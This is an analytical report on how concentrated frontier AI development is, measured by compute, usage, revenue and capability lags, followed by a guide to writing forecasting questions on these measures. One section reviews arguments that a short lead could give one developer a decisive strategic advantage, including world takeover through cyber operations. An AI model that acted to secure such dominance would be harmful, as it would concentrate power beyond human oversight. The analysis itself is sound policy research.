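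It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's computing power goes to frontier AI. Epoch AI starts with the chips each parent company owns, subtracts those not yet in operation, and estimates how much of the rest goes to the company's AI laboratory. Its central estimates are 46% for Google DeepMind and 52% for Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both involve a good deal of guesswork, because neither company says how much computing power it uses for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements. The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most precise, because SpaceX has published details of its two large Colossus data centres.

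| Developer | End of 2024, millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2025 (90% interval) | Share of the five, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 26% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59 to 0.79) | 10% |

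If these five were the whole market, the HHI at the end of 2025 would be

28.3² + 25.7² + 19.4² + 16.2² + 10.3² ≈ 2,210

and the effective number of developers would be 4.5. This isn't very sensitive to the guess about Google. Putting DeepMind at the top of its interval raises the HHI to about 2,440 and lowers the effective number to 4.1.

The HHI of 2,210 is easy to misuse, however. Most of it comes from the decision to cover five developers, since any group of five has an HHI of at least 2,000. The remainder is small, which shows that these five are fairly similar in size. The estimates also leave out Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work, and the computing power that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers. That computing power could be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own. The estimates leave out every Chinese developer too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026)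 attributes this largely to its researchers' greater familiarity with the American industry.

Adding small developers would barely change the effective number of developers. MiniMax and Zhipu together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025, so if spending is a rough guide to chips, they had fewer than 120,000 H100-equivalents between them. Including them at that size raises the count of developers from five to seven, but the effective number only from 4.5 to 4.7. ByteDance and Alibaba would probably make more difference, since both are much larger companies with many other uses for chips.

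### Frontier laboratories and the rest of the world's compute

The group's HHI was almost the same a year earlier, at about 2,190, so the five had not become more unequal. But over that year their combined computing power grew 4.2-fold, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. An index that covers only these five doesn't measure their growing share of the world total.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's operational AI compute at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. On the later estimates in the table, the five developers used about 38% of this compute. If installation took six months, only about 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the five developers' share would be 51% on the same estimates. But a longer delay would also reduce the estimates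 for Google and Meta, so a share below half seems more likely.

The rest goes to smaller developers, to companies running open-weight models, and to systems for jobs such as recommending videos, generating images and controlling robots. Nobody has estimated each user's share of it, so we can only put limits on the HHI for AI compute as a whole. The five known developers contribute about 330 points. If no other user has more compute than OpenAI, the total can't be much above 970, which means an effective number of at least 10.

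So the two ways of dividing compute lead to opposite conclusions about concentration. An HHI of 2,210 is above the 1,800-point threshold at which American antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated, while 970 is well below it. The lower figure is right for judging whether a few companies control AI computing in general. The higher one is more accurate for judging who can build and run frontier models, because chips that Meta needs for Instagram aren't available for that.

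The lower figure may not stay low for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year, while the world total triples. Their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Two companies with 40% each would alone contribute 3,200 points to the HHI, so the effective number would be at most about 3.

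Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, but OpenAI and Anthropic did grow faster than the industry in 2025, and by the end of the year they had 15% to 20% of the world's operational compute. They can't outgrow the industry forever, because once they use most of the world's chips, they can only grow as fast as manufacturers produce more. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion in 2026.

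Dividing chips by owner gives yet another result. Cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. At the end of 2025, Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents of its own in operation, Meta had 1.7 million and SpaceX had about 0.55 million. Counting only what these five developers or their parent companies owned, the HHI is roughly 4,600 and the effective number is 2.2, less than half the figure for use. (This leaves out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own a great many chips, so it shows how far apart owning and using are and isn't an estimate for the cloud industry.)

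A count of developers tends to make frontier AI look less concentrated than it is, because it gives Zhipu the same weight as OpenAI. Lags and ratings have the same bias when used to compare the power of two developers or countries. The American developers' shares may also have changed considerably since these estimates. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent from SpaceX all of Colossus 1, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

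### Use and revenue

Chinese developers can look dominant when measured by use. In mid-July 2026, the five models with the most weekly tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu. All five were open-weight, according to Axios. In the week to 22 November, OpenRouter's users processed 210 trillion tokens. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that six of the top nine models were Chinese and attributes 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, to Chinese models.

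This lead was very new. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites figures from the American broadcaster CNBC that put the Chinese share at only 6% to 13% in February. For the week of 5 to 11 October, the article gives Chinese models 87 trillion tokens and American models 19 trillion. These two figures leave out almost 40% of the week's total of 172 trillion, probably because they cover only the highest-ranked models. Their ratio of more than four to one is therefore not a reliable estimate of the two countries' shares, even on OpenRouter.

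Most of the revenue goes to American companies. In 2025, Zhipu earned $105 million, according to CAISI, and Anthropic earned $4.5 billion, about 43 times as much, according to Epoch AI. By 80,000 Hours' figures, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If these eight companies were the whole market, the two American ones would have 91% of revenue, the HHI would be at least 4,100, and the effective number would be at most 2.4. Concentration is probably lower than this, because the calculation leaves out Google and other companies whose AI revenue is hard to separate from the rest of their business.

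The two shares point in opposite directions mainly because prices differ so much. Axios quotes an AI investor who expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. It also quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. If both figures held for every query, the two companies' share of spending would be

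(5 × 50) ÷ (5 × 50 + 95 × 1) ≈ 72%

They would have 5% of the use and nearly three quarters of the money. A fiftyfold price difference is the top of Krikorian's range, but even at tenfold they would still collect about 34% of the money.

Token counts are also a poor measure of work. A model that needs twice as many tokens as another to finish the same job is counted as being used twice as much. Scaling01 finds that K3 reasons less efficiently than American models, so token counts may exaggerate how much work Chinese models do.

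OpenRouter's users are also a narrow sample. They are developers who want to choose among hundreds of models, so they are probably more sensitive to price and more willing to switch than most customers. Epoch AI calls OpenRouter's rankings somewhat misleading, partly because most people who use Claude probably don't do so through OpenRouter.

A rough calculation suggests that OpenRouter accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's business. Claude Opus 5.5 processed about 5 trillion tokens there in the second week of October. Even at an average of $10 per million tokens (an invented price), that would have brought in $50 million. In May, Anthropic's revenue was running at close to $45 billion a year, or about $865 million a week. Other Claude models would add to the OpenRouter figure, but Anthropic's total revenue had probably also grown since May.

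OpenRouter therefore probably overstates the Chinese share of use outside China. It could understate the Chinese share of worldwide use, because it misses most Chinese customers who buy directly from Chinese companies and anyone running downloaded weights on their own machines. Revenue has a clearer bias. It overstates how concentrated use is, because free and cheap models bring in little or no revenue.

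Usage shows better than revenue whose models people depend on and whose choices about a model's behaviour affect them. Revenue is more useful for judging who can pay for the next model. For example, Zhipu's 2025 revenue would have covered less than six days of Anthropic's spending on compute that year.

Revenue can understate how much a company can spend, because investors also provide money. Anthropic's compute bill of $6.8 billion in 2025 was one and a half times its revenue. Zhipu was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by July. If it can raise money at that valuation, its revenue is a poor guide to the size of its next training run.

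### Shared suppliers, investors and governments

Five developers aren't fully independent if one company can cut off supplies to several of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta relied mainly on Nvidia's chips, though Meta got about a fifth of its compute from Nvidia's rival AMD. Together they had 55% of the compute in the table. If Nvidia had refused to sell to them, all three would have struggled to expand, but the developer count would have stayed at five.

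Nvidia's 98% share of data-centre GPUs in 2023 overstates its position, because some of the main alternatives aren't GPUs. Google got about three quarters of its computing power from its own processors, called TPUs, and Anthropic used chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. A chip supplier also has less immediate power than the owner of a data centre. Chips keep working after their manufacturer stops selling new ones, whereas a cloud company could in principle cut off a customer's access immediately.

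Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana had the computing power of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025, almost certainly all or mostly for Anthropic. That was around 40% of the computing power Anthropic used. Amazon also depended on Anthropic, which probably used more than half of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had deployed. Amazon would have had trouble finding another customer of that size, which gives Anthropic some protection that a list of its suppliers wouldn't show.

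Some of these suppliers are also competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, which owns DeepMind, and from SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI. It agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, more than twice what it had spent on all its compute in 2025. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX from October 2026. A rival that owns the data centre could raise the price or decline to renew, if the contract allows it. These deals can make the frontier more competitive by giving Anthropic the chips to keep up, but they can also make Anthropic less independent.

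Large technology companies have bought stakes in many laboratories, and these stakes can also link competitors. A company that profits from two rivals has less reason to want them to undercut each other, though a small stake may give it little influence over either. Stock market listings could spread ownership more widely. Zhipu is already listed, and Bloomberg reported in mid-November 2026 that Anthropic was days away from listing.

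Governments have the broadest reach. All five developers in the table are American, so grouping their compute by the government with authority over it gives an HHI of 10,000 and an effective number of 1. This is an extreme way to count, because courts, legislatures and the companies themselves can resist an order, and formal authority over a company isn't the same as control of what its models do. But an order that took effect could apply to all five at once.

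Google is probably the most independent of the five. It designs its own processors, owns its data centres and can pay for DeepMind out of the profits from its other businesses. But it also buys chips from Nvidia and Broadcom, has arranged to rent more from SpaceX, and has to obey American law.

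## How much advantage a lead of a few months gives

In late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models three to seven months behind the best American ones. That gap could be close to a tie or a commanding lead, depending on how much the leaders' models improve in those months. A lead of a few months hardly matters in an industry whose products change slowly, but it could matter a great deal if models can do twice as much work by the end of that time.

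### From a lag to a ratio

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. If this horizon doubles at a steady rate, a lag converts into a ratio:

leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 8-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
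| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 months | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

All three doubling times have some support. METR found that the length of tasks models can handle doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. scaling01 uses four months for software engineering. If the leader's model can handle 16-hour tasks, the model of a follower eight months behind can handle tasks of about 7 hours if the doubling time is seven months, and 2.5 hours if it is 89 days.

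The lag in the formula must be backward-looking, meaning the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, because the ratio measures how much the leader has improved over that time. The formula also assumes smooth progress, so it would miss a sudden jump like the one in cyber capability in April 2026.

The measurements are less reliable than the arithmetic. In May 2026, METR said that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about where the best models already were. The tasks are mostly in software, and a model that succeeds half the time may be far from dependable. The lag should also be measured on similar tasks. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 did worst on long pieces of work, so using a lag from a general index would probably make the ratio too small.

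If the leader's model has a time horizon of 16 hours and its rival's has a horizon of 4 hours, only the leader's has a good chance of finishing a ten-hour job that nobody can split into smaller pieces. This fourfold lead makes no difference to a customer whose tasks all take an hour. If both horizons keep doubling every four months, the ratio stays at four but the range of jobs that only the leader can do gets wider, because the horizons reach 128 and 32 hours after a year.

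Scaling01 expects two or three more years of this trend to produce AI that can do work that takes people months or years. Starting from 16-hour tasks, the trend would reach tasks of about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, in two years and about 8,000 hours, or four years of work, in three. A developer eight months behind the leader would then have a model that can do a one-year project, while the leader's model can do a four-year project. This extrapolates far beyond anything METR can measure now.

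### When a short lead could be decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a short lead could be enough. He calls a lead big enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a lead is big enough depends on how long it is compared with the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A leader six months ahead of its nearest rival would finish a takeoff lasting weeks before the rival had started. The same lead would give little advantage in a takeoff lasting decades, because several projects would go through it at the same time.

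*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that the argument relies heavily on a fast takeoff. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) tried to show that a slower takeoff could have the same result. He accepted, for the sake of argument, a forecast that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He then argued that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the last two centuries could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage.

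The same conversion shows how much Kokotajlo's conclusion depends on the speed of progress. An eight-month lead equals 30 years only if progress is 45 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and a four-month lead only if it is 90 times as fast. Kokotajlo says a lead that narrows to six months would be like 15 to 150 years, but at 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution it would be like only 5 to 50. The low end of that range falls well short of his own requirement unless progress has sped up further by then.

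Kokotajlo argues that a single project doesn't have to innovate faster than the rest of the world put together, as long as it keeps more innovations to itself than any one rival does. If the leader has 50 secret innovations and each of ten rivals has 20, the rivals have 200 between them, but each can use only its own 20 and whatever is public, so the leader is ahead of every one of them. He put the chance that some AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage in this kind of future at 30% or more, though he called this an argument by analogy and wasn't very confident in it.

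He later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, staying a year ahead takes ten times as many secret ideas. He compares two developers that make all their own progress to identical cars speeding up on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public ideas are like a strong wind pushing both cars, and if most of the progress comes from them, the gap in seconds shrinks.

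This effect can be large. In an invented example, a leader is 60 ideas ahead in a field that produces 10 a month, so it has a six-month lead. The pace then rises to 90 public ideas a month, and each month the leader finds 10 more in secret while the follower finds 8. After a year, the leader is 84 ideas ahead, but the follower gains 98 ideas a month and would reach the leader's current position in only 26 days.

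It is less clear that this refutes the original conclusion. One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If it does, the leader in this example has become stronger even though its lead has shrunk from six months to under one. I therefore think a published lag means little without the pace of progress. If the lag stays at seven months while the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the ratio between leader and follower rises from 2 to 3.4.

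### Leaks, rivals and physical limits

Leaks shorten a lead but may not eliminate it. Bostrom notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that staff carry ideas between companies, but that copying an idea takes time and effort, so whoever had it first keeps a brief monopoly even if the idea is public. Training a new model also takes time, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example. If the leader's horizon doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 while the follower trained.

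Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. His historical example is the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies worked inside it, but the Soviet Union still took another four years to build its own bomb. The example also counts against short leads being decisive, because the United States was the only nuclear power for those four years and didn't take over the world. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's chapter, one participant thought the United States could have done so if it had been ruthless enough. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry.

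The followers' combined resources are a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, ten rivals that pooled their secrets would have 200 innovations against the leader's 50. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking to one another. Publishing weights and methods, as many Chinese developers do, provides some of the same benefit without a formal agreement.

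The reading group also discussed an estimate that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that even this would leave it with only a modest share of world output. He thought a company that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize everyone else's. The leaders are much larger now. Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 was running at about 45 times that budget, but it would still need an enormous increase, roughly 220-fold, to reach the same output.

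A company might not have to outproduce everyone, however. Kokotajlo imagines it gaining influence over a government through lobbying and manipulation rather than war. He still thinks 30% of the strategically relevant research would probably be enough for a decisive advantage if one corporation had it at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. If compute is a rough guide to research, no developer had reached that level at the end of 2025, when OpenAI used an estimated 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute. But OpenAI used 28% of the compute of the five largest American developers, so how close it came to 30% depends on whether the rest of the world's compute is used for strategically relevant research.

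A leader also has to turn better models into real-world power. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* examines what materials each route to dominance requires and how long someone would have to control the AI to complete it. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium and biological weapons need a laboratory, whereas cyberweapons need only a computer. A lead of a few months is therefore most dangerous in cyber operations. Building factories or an army could easily take longer than the lead lasts, and a rival that saw it happening could respond, perhaps by sabotaging the leader's data centres.

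### Old capabilities spread while new ones stay exclusive

A lead can be valuable without being decisive. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how AI can become available to more and more people while the same few developers stay ahead. They note that the cost of training a model to classify 93% of the images in a standard test correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 by 2021, because chips had become cheaper and training methods had improved.

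In their model, a developer's performance depends on how much it spends and on how efficiently money turns into performance at the time:

performance = f_t(investment), where f_(t+1)(investment) > f_t(investment)

When efficiency improves, any fixed level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which every developer gets better performance for the money it already spends. This includes the biggest spender, which then reaches a level of performance that nobody else can afford.

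Suppose that a leader spends $1 billion a year on training, a second company spends $100 million and a research group spends $1 million. Only the leader can afford some capability X at first, and efficiency then improves tenfold every year:

| Year (invented figures) | Cost of capability X | Who can train it | What the leader's budget would have cost to match in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | Leader | $1 billion |
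| 1 | $100 million | Leader, second company | $10 billion |
| 2 | $10 million | Leader, second company | $100 billion |
| 3 | $1 million | All three | $1 trillion |

After three years, everyone has capability X, so someone who counts the developers above that fixed level would correctly conclude that power had spread. Someone who looks at the newest capabilities would also be right to conclude that the leader has had each of them to itself for a year. The second company's lag shows neither change because it is one year throughout.

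The lag in this example follows from two numbers:

lag in years = log(ratio of spending) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the same tenfold difference in spending would give a lag of 2.1 years. So a short lag can mean that the follower has nearly as many resources as the leader, or that the whole field is moving fast. Epoch AI's figures on compute spending suggest that the second explanation deserves a good deal of weight, though people who cite a short lag as evidence against concentration usually have the first in mind.

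How much the leader gains from being first depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where models have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. When performance is this close to the maximum, the leader can't improve much and the followers catch up. By contrast, slightly better performance can win nearly everything in contests such as financial trading and lawsuits. Some capabilities also appear suddenly as models improve, and the first developer to reach one may have a monopoly on it for a while.

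The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that better methods reach everyone equally, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. Dropping the first two assumptions usually helps the leader. The compute for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and smaller developers couldn't raise their budgets nearly as fast. OpenAI published GPT-2's methods and data but almost nothing about GPT-4's. Dropping the third assumption helps everyone else, since a company can download Kimi K3 without paying to train it.

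A lead of a few months also gives other people time to prepare before the leader's new capabilities spread, as Anthropic's partners could with Mythos Preview. Pilz and colleagues warn that this time won't help equally in every field. A better model might find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, but a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

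### What economists know about technology gaps

In 2005, Philippe Aghion and four co-authors published the standard economic model of how the distance between leaders and followers affects the effort each makes to innovate. In the model, two firms in an industry either have equally good technology or one is a step ahead. Stronger competition makes evenly matched firms innovate more, because they want to escape it. It can make a firm that is behind innovate less, because catching up earns it a smaller profit.

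For example, suppose that a firm with a lead earns 100 and its follower earns nothing. If competition between level firms is mild and each earns 50, moving ahead is worth another 50 and catching up is also worth 50. If competition is fierce and each earns only 10, moving ahead is worth 90 and catching up is worth 10. (This leaves out what firms expect to earn later, which the full model includes.)

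The first half of this fits the American frontier quite well, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close enough that each has a strong reason to release something better. The second half fits Chinese developers less well. Being behind and in a price war should discourage them, but they keep releasing better models. Many have profitable businesses elsewhere, and investors or the government may value their position for reasons other than this year's profit.

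The 2005 model also assumes that a leader never gets more than one step ahead, because when it innovates again, the follower automatically copies its previous step. A leader therefore has no reason to innovate until the follower draws level. AI leaders, however, keep innovating while they are ahead. Each has several rivals close behind, and some leaders think a larger lead would be worth much more than a small one.

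Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates use a model that lets the gap between leaders and followers grow larger, and they examine what happens when knowledge spreads more slowly between them. Leaders become safer from copying, followers get discouraged and invest less, and industries become more concentrated. They argue that slower diffusion is the main reason American markets have become more concentrated and have had fewer new firms since the 1980s. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from testing which change in the model best reproduces those trends.

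Akcigit and Ates's argument about copying applies fairly well to AI. If they are right, the leaders' secrecy, their safeguards against distillation and the limits on rented chips could eventually discourage followers as well as slow them down. There was little sign of this by late 2026, since the number of developers was still growing. Open-weight releases also spread the technology unusually effectively, because they give away a finished model and not just the knowledge of how to make it.

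A lead can also reinforce itself, which the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage. Better models bring more customers, customers bring revenue and experience, and the leader uses both to build the next model, until followers can't realistically catch up. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about RAND's report, points out that similar models don't have to produce similar economic results. DeepSeek's success might show that the race tends towards a tie, or it might only have blocked one route to dominance for a while.

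Pilz and colleagues think a leader could keep its position even after losing its technical lead, for example by building its models into products that customers find hard to leave. Followers could then match all of the leader's benchmark scores and still have few customers.

### Whether AI research is widening the lead

The strongest reason to expect leads to grow is that developers with more compute can run more AI systems on their own research, as Epoch AI points out. In April 2026, Epoch guessed that the gains from doing so were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expected this to change within a few years.

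Developers' own figures have risen quickly since then. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. But Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that take a researcher a few days. However, OpenAI said people still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

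The capability scores are ambiguous about whether a lead reinforces itself. On the ECI, scaling01 finds that Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year in July 2026, or 18 without Mythos Preview. Zhipu was improving by 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot by 14 each. Anthropic's rate is what we would expect from a self-reinforcing lead, but OpenAI had the same advantages and improved more slowly than Zhipu. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025. Scaling01 suspects that distillation and preparation for the tests explain part of this, so the trend doesn't rule out a growing lead in less visible work.

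Followers can use AI in their research too. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at optimising the low-level programs that run on AI chips, and this optimisation makes experiments faster and cheaper. Once Moonshot published the model's weights, every other follower could use it for the same purpose.

A lag measured in months would also be slow to show the effect. Suppose a follower is eight months behind when AI speeds up the leader's research by 20% and the follower's by 10%. After a year, the leader has made 14.4 months of progress at the old pace and the follower has made 13.2, so the gap has grown from 8 months of progress to 9.2. But the leader now makes that much progress in 7.7 months, so the published lag has fallen. It wouldn't return to eight months until 16 months after the speed-up began. The developers' rates of improvement are therefore a better first check for a self-reinforcing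 lead than the lag.

### A safety policy that depends on the lead

The size of a lead already affects what one developer has promised to do. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer do so without a significant lead over its competitors.

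In his work on openness, Bostrom worries that a tighter race makes it less likely that a developer can both win and use safety measures that cause delay. A company with a two-month lead that pauses for three months ends up a month behind, unless its rivals pause too.

Under a policy like this, the relevant lead is the one over the closest competitor, not over Chinese or open-weight models. Anthropic might be six months ahead of Moonshot but only a few weeks ahead of OpenAI, which would leave it little room to pause. It also has a commercial reason to judge its lead too small for a pause, although it has a political reason to call the American lead large when it argues for export controls. Anthropic knows how good its own unreleased models are, but it can't test OpenAI's.

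## Writing and resolving forecasting questions on these measures

A good forecasting question has a rule clear enough that a stranger applying it on the resolution date would reach the same answer as the person who wrote it. Such a rule is difficult to write for counts, lags and ratings, because developers keep their compute secret, testing firms revise their indices, and leaderboards change what they display. Existing questions about several of these measures on forecasting sites have already run into most of these problems.

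### Questions about training compute

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), one of the most careful examples, asks separately for American and other entities whether one will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The question opened on 17 September 2025. It resolves on the developer's own statement if there is one, and otherwise on Epoch AI's estimate, even if that estimate is speculative. The model must have a publication date no later than 31 May 2027. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2025) reports a mid-December 2025 consensus of 81% for an American entity and 55% for any other.

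The event may already have happened, since press reports about GPT-6 Astra's hardware are consistent with a run of up to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If OpenAI discloses nothing, the administrators will wait for an estimate from Epoch AI. They can consult other experts only if Epoch AI stops publishing estimates, so if it keeps publishing but never covers Astra, the rules set no limit on the wait. A question about compute needs a deadline for estimates and a default if none arrives, such as excluding the model.

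The rules also have a gap for joint projects. Forecasters find American models by filtering Epoch AI's data for those whose country "is exactly" the United States, and the others by filtering for those whose countries don't include the United States. A model built jointly by an American and a Gulf company would pass neither filter.

Relying on a government to resolve a question can be worse. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would determine before 2026 that a model had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, when its forecasters gave a 90% chance of Yes. That same day, President Trump revoked the executive order that had set up federal reporting at that threshold, which probably explains the annulment. The forecasters received no credit, even though they may have been right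 about the compute.

A poor choice of unit can also spoil a question. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2030, what will be the difference (in FLOP)* (2025) compares the largest models from non-authoritarian and authoritarian countries. It opened on 27 January 2025, when the largest run on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and its answer range ends at 5 × 10^26. Grok-3 came out three weeks later, and on Epoch AI's estimates the gap probably rose to more than 4 × 10^26. Yet in July the median of 23 forecasters was only 3.1 × 10^25. If the two sides' largest runs in 2030 are 10^29 and 5 × 10^28 FLOP, the difference will be a hundred times the top of the range. A question about the ratio would have avoided this problem, because one side would have only twice as much compute as the other.

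### Betting on first place

Traders bet far more money on Arena's rankings. On a prediction market, they buy contracts that pay $1 if something happens, so a price of 28 cents implies a probability of about 28%. Polymarket asks every month which company's model will be first on Arena's text leaderboard, while Kalshi asks which model will be first. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) gives the results of both from August 2025 to October 2026.

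Google won the first six months on Polymarket, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won in October. The month-end leader changed only twice in those 15 months, which is much steadier than on the ECI, where the median model stayed in first place for seven weeks. However, the two rankings measure different things, and a monthly check misses any change that reverses before the next one. On 24 November, traders gave Google a 97% chance of winning that month too, and its models held the top three places.

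Kalshi's results don't always match Polymarket's. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost. Someone who correctly expected Anthropic to lead in September could have bought a contract on the wrong Claude model, or found no contract on the right one. Polymarket's version is better for studying concentration because its contracts are on companies.

Even a question about companies can count models by accident. Polymarket's market on second place for December 2025, which Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* reproduces, asked who owned the model with the second-highest score. The answer was Google, which had also won the market for first place. Polymarket's *Second-best AI Lab end of October?*, opened in August 2026, ranks laboratories instead, so one company can't take both places. (It had attracted only $9,420 in early trading, too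 little for its prices to mean much.)

Second place has also gone to a company that ranked lower on other measures. Alibaba took it in October 2025, according to Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of October?*, but was fifth at best on the ECI, behind OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google.

### Ties, style and a leaderboard that keeps changing

Kalshi's contract terms, *TOPMODEL*, rank models by "Rank (UB)", the best position each could hold given the margins of error, so several models can share first place. Ties go to the model with the highest score, then the most votes, then the earliest release. Polymarket uses alphabetical order as its final tiebreaker. Arena has since given every model a unique rank and moved the ties to a separate "rank spread".

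The change does not affect first place, because the model with the highest score always has a best possible rank of 1 and wins the tie-break, but it could affect second place. Suppose A scores 1,500 ± 5, B scores 1,490 ± 3 and C scores 1,485 ± 15. B is clearly below A, but C has so few votes that it might be level with A. C therefore comes second by Rank (UB), while B comes second by score.

Two markets with the same title can also treat ties differently. Robinhood's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* required a model to be the "sole" leader in 2025. In Polymarket's version, reproduced by Accrue under the same title, a tie for the highest score was enough.

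Question writers also have to choose whether to use Arena's style adjustment. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the leaderboard, introduced it to separate the content of an answer from its length and formatting. With the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most frontier models, while the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose to third on hard prompts. An open-weight developer's rank could therefore depend on whether the question uses the adjusted scores.

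Polymarket has run markets with style control on and off. Google won both kinds in September and December 2025, so the setting didn't affect the result in those months. But the markets with style control on were worded differently. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* specifies style control "on", while Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* says "default (style control on)". If Arena had changed its default before the check, "default" and "style control on" would have meant different settings. It is safer to name the setting and leave out the default.

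Leaderboards can also add new kinds of score. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, Arena began ranking some models with AutoEvals, which predict people's preferences instead of collecting new votes, on 30 July 2026. Polymarket's second-place market, which opened 13 days later, excludes AutoEvals scores. A question that runs for a year should specify from the start that it uses scores based on human votes.

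The rules should also require the tested model to be the one that people can use. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was a version customised to appeal to voters, and promised to add the public version (Willison, 2025). A market that closed before Arena added it could have resolved in Meta's favour because of a model Meta hadn't released.

Finally, the source a question relies on can disappear. Under Polymarket's 2025 rules, the market would then use "another resolution source", but traders could not know which one. Under its 2026 rules, the market would resolve to "Other", which would pay people who bet on an unlisted company just because a website had closed. Annulling the question is fairer, unless it names a substitute in advance.

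### When scores, models or companies change

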